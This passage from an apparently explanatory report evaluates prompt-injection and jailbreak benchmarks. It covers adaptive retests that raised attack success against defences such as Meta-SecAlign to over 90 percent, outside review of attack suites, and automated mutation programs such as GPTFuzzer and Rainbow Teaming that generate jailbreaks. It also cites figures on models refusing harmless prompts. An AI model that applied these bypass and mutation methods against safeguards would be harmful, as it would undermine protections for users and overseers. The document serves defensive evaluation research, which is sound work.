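Keeping the suite secret, as MLCommons does, may not break the connection, because people who build defences can still read the same papers as the suite's designers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes prompt-injection benchmarks as having the most uniform methods of any group it surveys, so a secret suite built in the usual way would probably resemble the public ones.

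Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran an experiment that helps test this reply, although they were not studying secrecy. They built a filter in which a language model rewrites the output of the assistant's tools to remove suspicious instructions. The filter reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero. To check that the model had not memorised AgentDojo, they repeated the experiment with models whose training data ended before the suite appeared, and the rate stayed close to zero.

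AgentDojo was therefore effectively secret from the models in the filter. Yet a sequence of stronger attacks, some of them adapted to the defence, raised the attack success rate from 0 to 30 percent on the part of AgentDojo that simulates workplace chat. The filter had scored well because the original tests were weak, not because they had leaked. The filter's designers did know AgentDojo, so the case is not a perfect experiment, but they used the same filter on four suites without adjusting it to any of them.

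### Whether real attackers go beyond public techniques

The six documented cases that Chang and colleagues describe show that attacks outside the usual profile are practical. They do not show how common such attacks are, because Chang and colleagues chose them to differ from one another. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants in a public competition attacked 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on each. This is evidence of what determined people can do, but people who enter competitions are not a random sample of attackers.

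Many real attackers probably reuse public techniques, since most have no reason to invent a new method if a published one might work. This is a serious objection to the argument. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can be useful because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A static suite of public techniques can measure that benefit.

How much the objection matters depends on the mix of attackers and the kind of harm. Suppose that known techniques succeed against a system 1 percent of the time and new ones succeed 60 percent of the time. These figures are invented. If one attempt in ten uses a new technique, the overall success rate is:

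0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%

This rate is almost seven times the suite's figure, even though nine attempts in ten rely on known techniques. If only one attempt in 1,000 uses a new technique, the overall rate is about 1.06 percent, and the suite's figure is nearly right. An operator worried about a large volume of minor abuse could then rely on that figure, but one worried about a single catastrophic success could not, because a rare attacker with a new technique may be the one who causes it.

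The techniques available to the public also change. Attacks that the US AI Safety Institute's team developed for AgentDojo's office tasks also worked in its banking, travel and chat environments. In the competition, some families of attack worked across different models and scenarios. Once somebody publishes such an attack, people with little skill can copy it. A static suite that represented unskilled attackers well last year may therefore represent them badly now.

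### What happens when researchers retest defences

The most direct test of the conclusion is to attack a high-scoring defence again with methods designed to break it. Researchers first did this on a large scale with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can alter a picture so that a classifier mislabels it, and researchers had published many defences against such changes. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered pictures. Anish Athalye and colleagues broke more defences in 2018, as did Florian Tramèr and colleagues in 2020. These researchers often needed only variants of simple, known attacks.

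Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures gave it little protection against new ones. Developers protected classifiers better by generating new attacks throughout training, but only against the kinds of attack they generated. Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models.

The US AI Safety Institute compared old and new attacks on an assistant that used the updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in October 2024. The model was one of the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, and the strongest of these succeeded 11 percent of the time. The institute's staff then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent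 of the time.

Testing on held-out tasks rules out the possibility that the new attack worked only on tasks its makers had seen. The team tailored the attack to the model, but a real attacker with access to the model could do the same. Anyone who had seen only the older result would have expected about one attack in nine to succeed, but the new attack succeeded four times in five.

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues published a broader retest, covering 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive testing, the rates exceeded 90 percent for most defences. One filter did somewhat better, with an attack success rate of 71 percent. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted. Because automated judges can be fooled, they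 checked the successful attacks by hand.

These results are strong evidence that the original scores overstated protection against a capable attacker. They do not mean that nine in ten ordinary attacks would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources and chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. They also caution against ranking the defences by these figures, because their test procedures differed between defences.

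Meta-SecAlign is a language model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its results show how much the attacker and the test can affect a defence's score.

| Source of the result | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its developers | Static attacks in AgentDojo | 2% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Adaptive attacks in AgentDojo | 96% |
| Chang and colleagues | 40 rewritten AgentDojo cases | 17.5% |
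| Wang and colleagues | Adaptive attacks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps | 2.1% |

The last figure may overstate how well the training protects the assistant, because an assistant that cannot do its own job may also be unable to do the attacker's. In AppWorld, the tested assistant completed only 22.9 percent of its tasks even when nobody was attacking it, while an undefended assistant based on a different model completed 82.5 percent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* notes that the designers of another suite call this kind of protection "security by incompetence". A more capable model with the same training might be more useful to both its owner and an attacker.

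Other retests from 2026 found the same problem in newer systems. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a program that adapts its attacks based only on whether earlier ones succeeded or failed. Across six task suites and six models, it had a higher success rate than static attacks against many defences that had looked strong. The defences worked best when the user said exactly what the assistant should do, and much worse when the user left decisions to material that an attacker could alter, such as a document whose instructions the assistant was asked to follow. A suite with only precise user requests would therefore make defences look stronger than they are, even if its attacks were adaptive.

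Wang and colleagues tested eight defences in up to three environments and found none that combined strong security with strong performance on ordinary tasks. Some defences still helped. In AppWorld, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text reduced the attack success rate from 50 percent to about 21 percent. Nasr and colleagues had achieved a success rate of more than 95 percent against the same defence in AgentDojo, but with a different model and a different search. Wang and colleagues limited their search to 12 rounds per attack, so a more persistent attacker might have done better in AppWorld too.

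CaMeL, which does not depend on recognising attacks, held up best. One of Chang and colleagues' 40 rewritten cases succeeded against it, compared with seven against the undefended assistant. No attack succeeded against it in AppWorld, although this may be partly because attacks were difficult to deliver to CaMeL. Its scores seem to overstate protection less than those of other defences, but the assistant completes fewer tasks with it. When there was no attack, the assistant completed 33.7 percent of its AppWorld tasks with CaMeL and 82.5 percent without it. On a set of command-line tasks, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the assistant completed none of the tasks.

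## What outside reviewers can and cannot check

Designers who worry that a suite reflects their own expectations can show it to people who have different ones. External review is the examination of a suite by people who did not design it and do not answer to those who did. The term covers four different jobs:

- judging whether the listed attack families are relevant;
- naming families that the list lacks;
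- checking that the attacks run, and that the judge scores them, as the designers intended;
- writing new attacks.

A reviewer can do one of these jobs well without doing the others. Ten experts might agree that all eight families in the toy suite matter, and an engineer might confirm that all 800 tests run correctly, while the suite still lacks the ninth family. The developer could truthfully announce that outside experts had reviewed the suite, and many readers would assume that the experts had looked for missing families.

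### Judging the listed families

Psychologists have a similar problem when they write a questionnaire, and they often ask a panel of experts whether its questions are relevant. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) describes a common procedure, which Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each expert rates each item as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If *n* of the *N* experts call an item essential, its content validity ratio is:

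(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if every expert calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. If 8 of 10 reviewers call an attack family essential, its ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6.

An item passes if its ratio reaches a threshold, which depends on the size of the panel because a small panel can reach a given ratio more easily by luck. Eight votes out of ten and four out of five both give a ratio of 0.6. If every reviewer tossed a coin, at least 8 of 10 would choose "essential" about 5 percent of the time, and at least 4 of 5 about 19 percent of the time.

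The ratio can help designers drop families that waste tests. It gives no information about missing families, because nobody votes on them, and a narrower list can even score higher. Suppose seven of the toy suite's families have a ratio of 1 and the eighth has a ratio of 0.6, for an average of 0.95. If the designers delete the eighth family, the average rises to 1, although the suite now tests less.

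Voting also works badly when a proposal depends on knowledge that few reviewers have. One reviewer may have investigated an attack that most of the others have never seen. If only 2 of 10 reviewers call the attack's family essential, the ratio is −0.6 and the family fails. Designers would do better to judge these proposals by their evidence, such as a working example, and use the vote only for families that the whole panel understands.

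Even unanimous votes may reflect the reviewers' shared education. The panel in the 2025 study was ten psychology graduate students at one university. Ten security researchers who had read the same papers might agree just as readily about an attack suite and all overlook the same attacks.

### Why a second reader helps less than expected

Suppose designers ask outside readers to name the attack types that a suite lacks, and each reader overlooks half of them. If two readers' oversights were independent, both would miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of the types. But some types are harder to think of than others, so the two readers will tend to overlook the same ones and both miss more than 25 percent.

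Let *a* be the chance that reader A misses a particular type, and *b* the chance that reader B does. If the two work separately, the chance that both miss that type is *a* × *b*. For a type picked at random, the chance is the average of this product over all types:

P(both miss) = average(*a*) × average(*b*) + covariance(*a*, *b*)

The covariance is positive if the types that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if A's hard types tend to be easy for B. In this invented example, three readers are equally good on their own:

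| Attack types | Reader A misses | Reader B misses | Reader C misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Second half | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| All types | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A and B find the same half of the types hard, so together they miss (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9)/2 = 41 percent of the types. If their misses were independent, they would miss 25 percent, and the covariance adds the other 16 percentage points. A and C find opposite halves hard, so together they miss (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1)/2 = 9 percent.

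Adding B to A therefore reduces the missed share by only 9 points, while adding C reduces it by 41. A type that A has missed probably belongs to the half that A finds hard, so B has an 82 percent chance of missing it too. Adding more readers like A would help slowly. Sixteen of them would together miss about 9.3 percent, slightly more than A and C together.

### Evidence from independently written programs

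This argument comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams separately write their own versions of the same program, and the computer uses the output that most versions agree on. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work does not guarantee independent failures. They defined an input's difficulty as the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. They proved that unless every input is equally difficult, two separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts, and the excess equals the variance of the difficulty. Readers A and B are an example, since they have identical chances of missing each type.

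The excess of joint failures over what independence predicts can matter even more when each program rarely fails. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a typical program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 0.003 percent of inputs, but in the example they fail together on 0.37 percent, over 100 times as often.

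Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the covariance between the patterns replaces the variance. This covariance can be negative, as it is for readers A and C, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They used 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. All the students worked from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests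 before it entered the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of an extensively tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many.

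The students' different backgrounds did not prevent them from making the same mistakes. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. For example, more than one student remembered only one of the two ways an angle can show that three points lie on a line. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others, and students gave similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts were hardest.

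Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. A second opinion can still be useful despite the result. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that when Knight and Leveson simulated majority votes among three programs, the combinations were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some did worse than some single programs.

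Writing a program is only loosely similar to reviewing an attack suite. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, provide a closer comparison, because they applied the theory to people who look for faults. Their data came from an experiment with two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven computer science students looked for the faults by reading the code, and 36 by running tests. The combined results for the two programs were:

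| Pair of reviewers | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| One code reader and one tester | 20.6% | 18.9% |

Individually, code readers did better than testers, missing 42.6 percent of the faults compared with 48.3 percent. But a code reader would gain more from working with a tester than with another code reader. For example, 94 percent of testers missed one fault that only 15 percent of code readers missed. These estimates come from individual results, not from pairs who worked together, and cover only 16 faults, but they favour choosing reviewers who search in different ways.

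### Two kinds of independence

Reviewers can be independent of the developer, and so free to report unwelcome findings. They can also be statistically independent of one another, so that one reviewer missing an attack does not make another more likely to miss it. Two professors with no ties to a company may have read the same papers and have the same blind spots. A fraud investigator employed by the company may notice attacks that both professors miss, but may hesitate to publish them.

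Designers can reduce shared oversights by asking reviewers to list attack families before showing them the suite's own list. Otherwise, reviewers may spend their time improving the definitions they are shown. Reviewers should also submit their lists before talking to one another. Even then, a shared briefing can lead them all to similar lists. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note that separate programming teams can influence one another indirectly, for example when one team finds a fault in the common specification and managers send every team a correction.

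Designers can also give reviewers different starting points. One could work from reports of real incidents, another from a diagram of the system, and a third with only access to the finished product. At least one should question the assumptions behind the suite, including its seed requests, test environment and judge. A reviewer who sees only a list of attack families cannot notice that the test environment makes a whole kind of damage impossible. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge assumptions, and that AI developers have narrowed it to a search for flaws in finished models.

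AI models could make extra reviewers very cheap, but the same problem arises. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have cut the cost of writing programs so much that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of the same program. A developer could similarly ask one model to review an attack suite a hundred times, but much the same flaws would probably be hard to catch each time, so the last 99 reviews may add little.

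### Checking how attacks run and how judges score them

Reviewers who check the implementation have a clearer task than those who search for missing attack families, because they can compare the suite with its written rules. They can check that each attack produces a complete prompt, that the seed requests are harmful, and that the judge counts the right answers as successes. Correcting the errors they find can change a result greatly, as it did when Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected the Agent Security Bench suite.

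For such checks, reviewers need access to the tested model, the exact prompts, the model's answers and the version of the judge. Publishing runnable code also helps. Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS*, part of a collection of tests in a UK government code repository, lets anyone run the public part of a suite that Scale AI created. If a second implementation gives a different score, one of them contains a mistake or the rules are ambiguous.

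Checking a judge usually requires people to score some answers themselves. One researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check an automatic classifier of offensive answers, while others relied on students or collaborators. The field has no agreed standards for choosing annotators, so their scores are hard to compare.

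The right annotators also depend on the harm. Most people can recognise an insult, but few can tell whether instructions for a laboratory procedure would work. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) expect this problem to grow as models become more capable, because people will need more knowledge to judge the models' answers.

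### Outsiders who write attacks

*FORTRESS* (Christina Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) released 500 prompts that expert human red teamers had written to test safeguards against threats to national security and public safety. According to the suite's public leaderboard, Scale AI's *Fortress*, the full set has more than 1,010 prompts, and Scale AI keeps the rest private so that developers cannot train on them.

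Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it. A model that refuses everything therefore does badly on the harmless prompts. Among the models Scale AI tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of about 13 out of 100 but refused 21 percent of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek R1 refused fewer than 1 percent of them but had a risk score of 74.

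Each harmful prompt also has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions, which experts wrote to identify dangerous details in an answer. Three AI models answer each question, and the majority decides. If the majority answers yes to three of five questions, the response scores 60. This method captures partial help that a single verdict of safe or unsafe would hide. All three judges (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also appear in the rankings, so an outside reviewer can check whether they are lenient towards their own answers. A lenient judge would still need another judge's vote to change a score.

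Scale AI's red teamers wrote FORTRESS, so it is an external test for most of the developers whose models it evaluates. But their expertise does not count as outside review of the suite itself. Outside reviewers can check the public prompts, but most cannot check the private ones because Scale AI keeps them secret to prevent developers from seeing them.

The suite's three main areas are weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Scale AI derived them from US and international law. They classify prompts by harm, so covering them well does not show how many attack mechanisms the suite includes or whether safeguards work equally well across languages and countries. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) added the comparison across languages and countries, with 1,235 tasks that test the effects of switching between English and Korean and between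 American and Korean settings.

The American and British government institutes also wrote new attacks for AgentDojo, which were far more successful than the old ones. Reviewers could not have produced that result by only rating the old attacks for relevance. But a successful attack fills a gap in the list of attack families only if it uses a mechanism the list lacks, and someone still has to notice that it does.

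### What companies ask outsiders to do

Ahmad and colleagues describe four reasons for OpenAI to use external red teams: to discover new risks, test safeguards, obtain specialist knowledge and get an independent assessment. OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they know the existing results and the model's expected abilities. Outside experts can then refine or broaden the plan.

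This arrangement saves time, but it lets the company's expectations shape the search before the outsiders begin. The effect depends partly on the instructions. OpenAI often lets experts test the model however they choose in exploratory work, but it may specify the subjects and attackers to consider when the work is more structured. Outsiders have also helped write the lists. OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network*, an open call for experts, describes earlier work in which outsiders helped develop risk classifications for their own fields.

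OpenAI's examples show that these experts can find important problems. Testers of the image generator DALL-E found a category of indirect descriptions that got past its filters for sexual content, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Tests of GPT-4o's speech features showed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which was a new kind of failure rather than a variant of a known attack. But OpenAI chose the examples, and Ahmad and colleagues do not report how many findings came from outsiders or how many problems the outsiders missed.

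Companies have committed to much less than OpenAI does in its more open-ended exercises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, the category in which the paper includes open-ended red teaming.

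These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. Still, a company can quietly drop a practice it never committed to, and is more likely to do so when a release is late.

In 2026, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, proposed more consistent reporting in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which makes seven recommendations. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, how often their safeguards block harmless requests, how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and what the model can do once they have. They would report separately on each major way they offer a model, since its safeguards can differ between platforms.

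Such a standard would make it much easier for outsiders to compare companies and check their scores. It could also spread one suite's blind spots across the industry, because every developer would have reason to prepare for the same tests. Shared benchmarks would be safer if combined with attacks from people who have not seen the benchmarks. GovAI also notes that most current evaluations focus on safeguards in the model and leave out parts of the wider system, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

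### Access, time, payment and freedom to publish

What reviewers find depends heavily on their working conditions. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six red-team exercises, five of them by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. They found large differences between members of the public and selected experts:

| Condition | Crowdworkers and event attendees | Selected experts |
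|---|---|---|
| Access | Only through an API, a connection for sending requests to the model | Usually through an API, sometimes to a version without safeguards |
| Time | About 30 to 50 minutes per task | Six to seven months of testing before release in two cases |
| Payment | Usually disclosed, for example as an hourly rate | Not disclosed |
| Publication | All 38,961 attacks from one exercise | Some examples, or none when the subject was national security |

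Short sessions can make reviewers more likely to miss the same attacks. Feffer and colleagues found that some people with limited time kept testing areas where harmful answers were easy to get, and that harder areas might receive no tests. A hundred people working this way will probably all miss the same difficult attacks. Ten people with a week each might find more, even if the total hours are similar.

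The best version for reviewers to test depends on what they want to learn. Ahmad and colleagues point out that an early version without safeguards can reveal a model's capabilities, but not how the finished product will behave. A version with nearly all its safeguards gives a better estimate of that behavior, although it may lack the monitoring and account bans that users will face. Only the released product has all of these protections, but testing it comes too late to prevent the release.

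Reviewers who depend on a company for their next contract may soften their criticism, but only people who can afford to work for nothing can review unpaid. Even unpaid reviewers may benefit from early access, which Ahmad and colleagues warn may give red teamers an advantage in their own research or business. Outsiders who avoid any arrangement with the developer can lose access. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees reported that OpenAI had banned the interviewee's laboratory from its API because the laboratory's red-team research produced harmful content. Independent reviewers need permission to test, and the company should not be able to withdraw it because it dislikes the results.

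Describing a new attack can help people who want to use it, which is a good reason to limit publication. But reviewers can keep the attack private for a while and still publish how much time and access they had, which tasks they did and which areas they did not test. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports identify important risks that the team knowingly left out. They add that the cost of an exercise seems fairly safe to disclose, yet the full cost was not published for any of the six exercises.

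### Whether outside review is security theatre

Security theatre is the use of measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues use the term for the way companies and policymakers sometimes present red teaming as an answer to every AI risk. A sceptic could argue that outside review, too, mainly lends the developer credibility without finding much.

The six exercises support only part of this view. All of them revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Some involved outsiders more than others, so not all of these findings can be credited to external review. The exercises also came from public reports, and companies may be less willing to publicise a search that found nothing. Even so, they are evidence against the claim that red teams rarely find anything.

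None of the six exercises led a developer to cancel a release. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the exercises were for show, because a cancelled model would be less likely to have a public report. The developers may also have fixed the problems well enough to justify a release. But they often gave few details about their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether these had worked.

More seriously, reviewers who find a danger may be unable to do anything about it. Feffer and colleagues suggest that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while external teams are more willing to recommend it but often lack the power to enforce it. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, also call for thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks that red teams discover. Majumdar and colleagues add that red teaming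 becomes a performance if nobody tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks that the fixes create no new ones.

The sceptic is therefore largely right about credibility but wrong to expect reviewers to find little. An announcement that twelve outside experts reviewed a suite deserves little weight unless the developer discloses which of the four jobs they did, under what conditions, and what changed as a result. If they only rated the listed families, even a unanimous vote is no reason to think the list is complete.

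## How automated mutation produces new attacks

Outside experts can write only as many attacks as their time allows. A program can turn a few dozen existing attacks into thousands of new ones without further human work. This is attack mutation, the automatic production of new attacks by altering or combining old ones. (Software engineers use "mutation testing" for something else, planting faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them.)

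### The loop

Most mutation programs repeat the same steps:

1. Keep a pool of attacks, which people usually supply at the start.
2. Select one attack from the pool, or two to combine.
3. Apply a mutation operator, which is one rule for altering or combining attacks.
4. Use the new attack on a seed request and send the result to the tested system.
5. Let the judge score the answer.
6. Add the new attack to the pool if it is useful, and discard it otherwise.

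Common mutation operators reword an attack, shorten it, translate it or combine it with another. Applying each of the first three operators once to the toy suite's 40 variants would give 120 new attacks, and combining every pair of variants would give 780 more. All 900 would come from the same eight families as the originals.

The last step lets improvements accumulate, because an attack that works slightly better than its parent can have descendants that work better still. Designers disagree about which attacks to keep, and their choice strongly affects which attacks a program finds.

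### From software fuzzing to GPTFuzzer

The loop comes from fuzzing, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 1990 as a way of finding software bugs by feeding a program random or partly random inputs. A later tool called AFL keeps inputs that crash the program or make it follow a path that no earlier input had triggered, so it can make progress even without a crash.

In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) adapted this method to jailbreaks. They started with 77 human-written templates, each a reusable text with a gap for the harmful request. Random edits like AFL's would turn prose into nonsense, so they had ChatGPT edit the templates using five operators: writing a new template in the style of an old one, combining two templates, adding text, shortening and rephrasing.

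The program also needs a rule for choosing which template to mutate next. One rule that Yu and colleagues tested gives each template this score and picks the highest:

average reward + *c* × √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *N* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is how often the program has chosen that template, and *c* sets how strongly the formula favors rarely chosen templates. Suppose that after 100 rounds, with *c* at 0.5, one template has an average reward of 0.5 from 50 selections and another has 0.3 from two selections. Their scores are about 0.71 and 1.18, so the program chooses the second.

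Even with this rule, the search can concentrate on the descendants of an early success. GPTFuzzer's final rule arranges the templates in a family tree, sometimes returns to an older template instead of its latest descendant, and gives smaller rewards to longer lines of descent. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best template found this way worked on 60 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 55 under the scoring rule and 37 under random selection. The best original template worked on 20.

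The operators also worked better together than alone. When Yu and colleagues allowed only one operator, the best template's success rate ranged from 23 percent with shortening to 47 percent with combining.

All 77 original templates had failed on 46 of the requests. GPTFuzzer started from the five strongest templates and found a successful attack for each of the 46, after about 22 attempts on average. It still succeeded on 21 of them when it started only from templates that had never worked on this model for any request, though it needed far more attempts. Designers who drop an attack family because a few variants fail may therefore be dropping one that works.

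GPTFuzzer keeps only attacks that succeed. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code paths, but GPTFuzzer has access only to the model's answers, so it has no equivalent signal and discards unfamiliar approaches that fail. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that its templates often share expressions or structures, and that new patterns of attack are hard to find this way.

### Rainbow Teaming's grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) keeps attacks varied by storing them in a grid, with ten kinds of harm along one side and ten attack styles, such as role-play and misspelling, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for its combination. An attack competes only with others in its own cell, so a strong role-play attack cannot replace a weaker one that uses misspellings.

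In each round, the program picks an existing attack and a different cell, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell's kind of harm and then its style. If the result differs enough from its parent, the program sends it to the tested model. A language model acting as judge compares the answer with the one produced by the cell's current attack, and the program keeps the attack that produced the more harmful answer.

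After 2,000 rounds, about 92 percent of the attacks in the grid worked against two Llama models, and 98 percent worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures measure how much of the grid the program could fill with working attacks. They are higher than an ordinary attack success rate would be, because they count only the 100 attacks the search kept. The program did worse when Samvelyan and colleagues made it ignore earlier attacks or mutate them only within their own cells, so attacks for one kind of harm seem to help it find attacks for another.

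The program requests, for example, a misspelling attack on a certain subject, then files the result in that cell of the grid without checking that it belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this method because automatic classifiers make mistakes and because a model left to choose might skip whole categories. But a full grid may contain fewer styles than its labels suggest.

*GPTFuzzer* and *Rainbow Teaming* are now mainly of historical interest because later programs have changed nearly every part of the loop. *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores several attacks in each cell instead of one. *Genesis* (2025) applies the loop to AI agents that use websites, and builds a library of strategies written as plain descriptions or code. *AutoRISE* (2026) rewrites the code of the attack method instead of individual prompts. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes an agent that learns from experience which attack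 tools to use and in what order, although the agent's performance depends on how strong and varied the tools are.

### Adding attacks from new papers

Published research can also add new attacks to the pool. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaks and scores each paper for novelty and reported success. A language model turns promising methods into working code, or combines ideas from several papers. The program then tries each new attack on a small set of harmful requests. If fewer than 30 percent of the attempts succeed, it revises the code before adding the attack to its library.

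A separate part of the program selects attacks from this library for each request, using a record of which attacks and combinations have worked before. In the main experiment, the library started with four attacks developed by people, and the program added eight more. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The strongest competing search method varied from model to model:

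| Tested model | AutoRedTeamer | Best competing search method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 76% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 5% |

AutoRedTeamer was therefore clearly better on two of the four models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single fixed template written by an expert reached 14 percent, much closer to AutoRedTeamer's result than that of any competing search method. AutoRedTeamer needed 82 model calls to build its library and about 9 to 16 for each request, while its strongest competitor on most models needed about 60,000 in preparation.

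The eight added attacks contributed less than these results might suggest. On Llama 3.1 70B, the program reached 75 percent with only the four original attacks and 82 percent with all twelve, a gain of seven points. It reached 78 percent with only the new attacks, so they could replace the originals.

Unlike a fixed pool of attacks, a program that reads new papers keeps a suite up to date. But it can use only published attacks that it can turn into code and run without access to the model's internals. The trial favours attacks that succeed often, so the program may discard one that rarely works but exposes a weakness no other attack finds. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the language models inside AutoRedTeamer limit the quality and variety of what it finds.

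### Learning which combinations work

Some designers start with a collection so large that their main problem is choosing what to try. WildJailbreak, a public collection, includes about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics gathered from the internet. Pairing one request with one tactic gives about 672 million combinations, and adding a second tactic gives more than eight trillion. An earlier program, WildTeaming, picked combinations at random.

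*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces random choice with a small neural network that learns from each result. In every round, the program draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic. The network predicts how likely each one is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is, then samples a score for each from the plausible range. The program picks the combination with the highest score, so it sometimes tries one whose prediction is uncertain. A language model writes an attack from that request and tactic, the tested model answers, and the program updates the network with the judge's verdict.

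Because the network represents texts with similar meanings by similar numbers, one result also changes its predictions for untried combinations. The program never reuses a combination that has succeeded, so it cannot raise its score with exact repeats.

Zymet and colleagues compared a cautious setting, which explores widely, with an aggressive one that concentrates on what has worked. Each search made 10,000 attempts. The results for Llama 3 70B show why an attack success rate alone is a poor measure of a search:

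| Selection method | Successful attempts | Different requests among the successes | Different tactics among the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 |
| Cautious | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 |
| Aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 |

The aggressive search succeeded about five times as often as random choice, but on only 22 percent more requests, because it succeeded about four times with each one. The cautious search had far fewer successes but covered the most requests. A developer would prefer the cautious search for finding out which subjects are poorly protected, but might prefer the aggressive one for collecting many safety training examples.

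The aggressive search had the highest count of tactics, but that may not make it the most varied, because different tactics can belong to the same family. When Zymet and colleagues grouped the cautious search's successful tactics by meaning, they found nine families, including fictional settings, role-play and obfuscation. These matched the types already known in WildJailbreak. The search had become much better at using the attack types in that collection, but had not found new ones.

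On HarmBench, the program succeeded on every request with Mistral 7B and on 93.4 percent with Llama 3 70B. It could make up to 150 attempts per request, which makes a high rate much easier to reach. The figures for competing methods came from an earlier paper. Zymet and colleagues also tested only three open-weight models and relied on automated judges. Each search took 70 to 120 hours of processor time.

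### What mutation can reach

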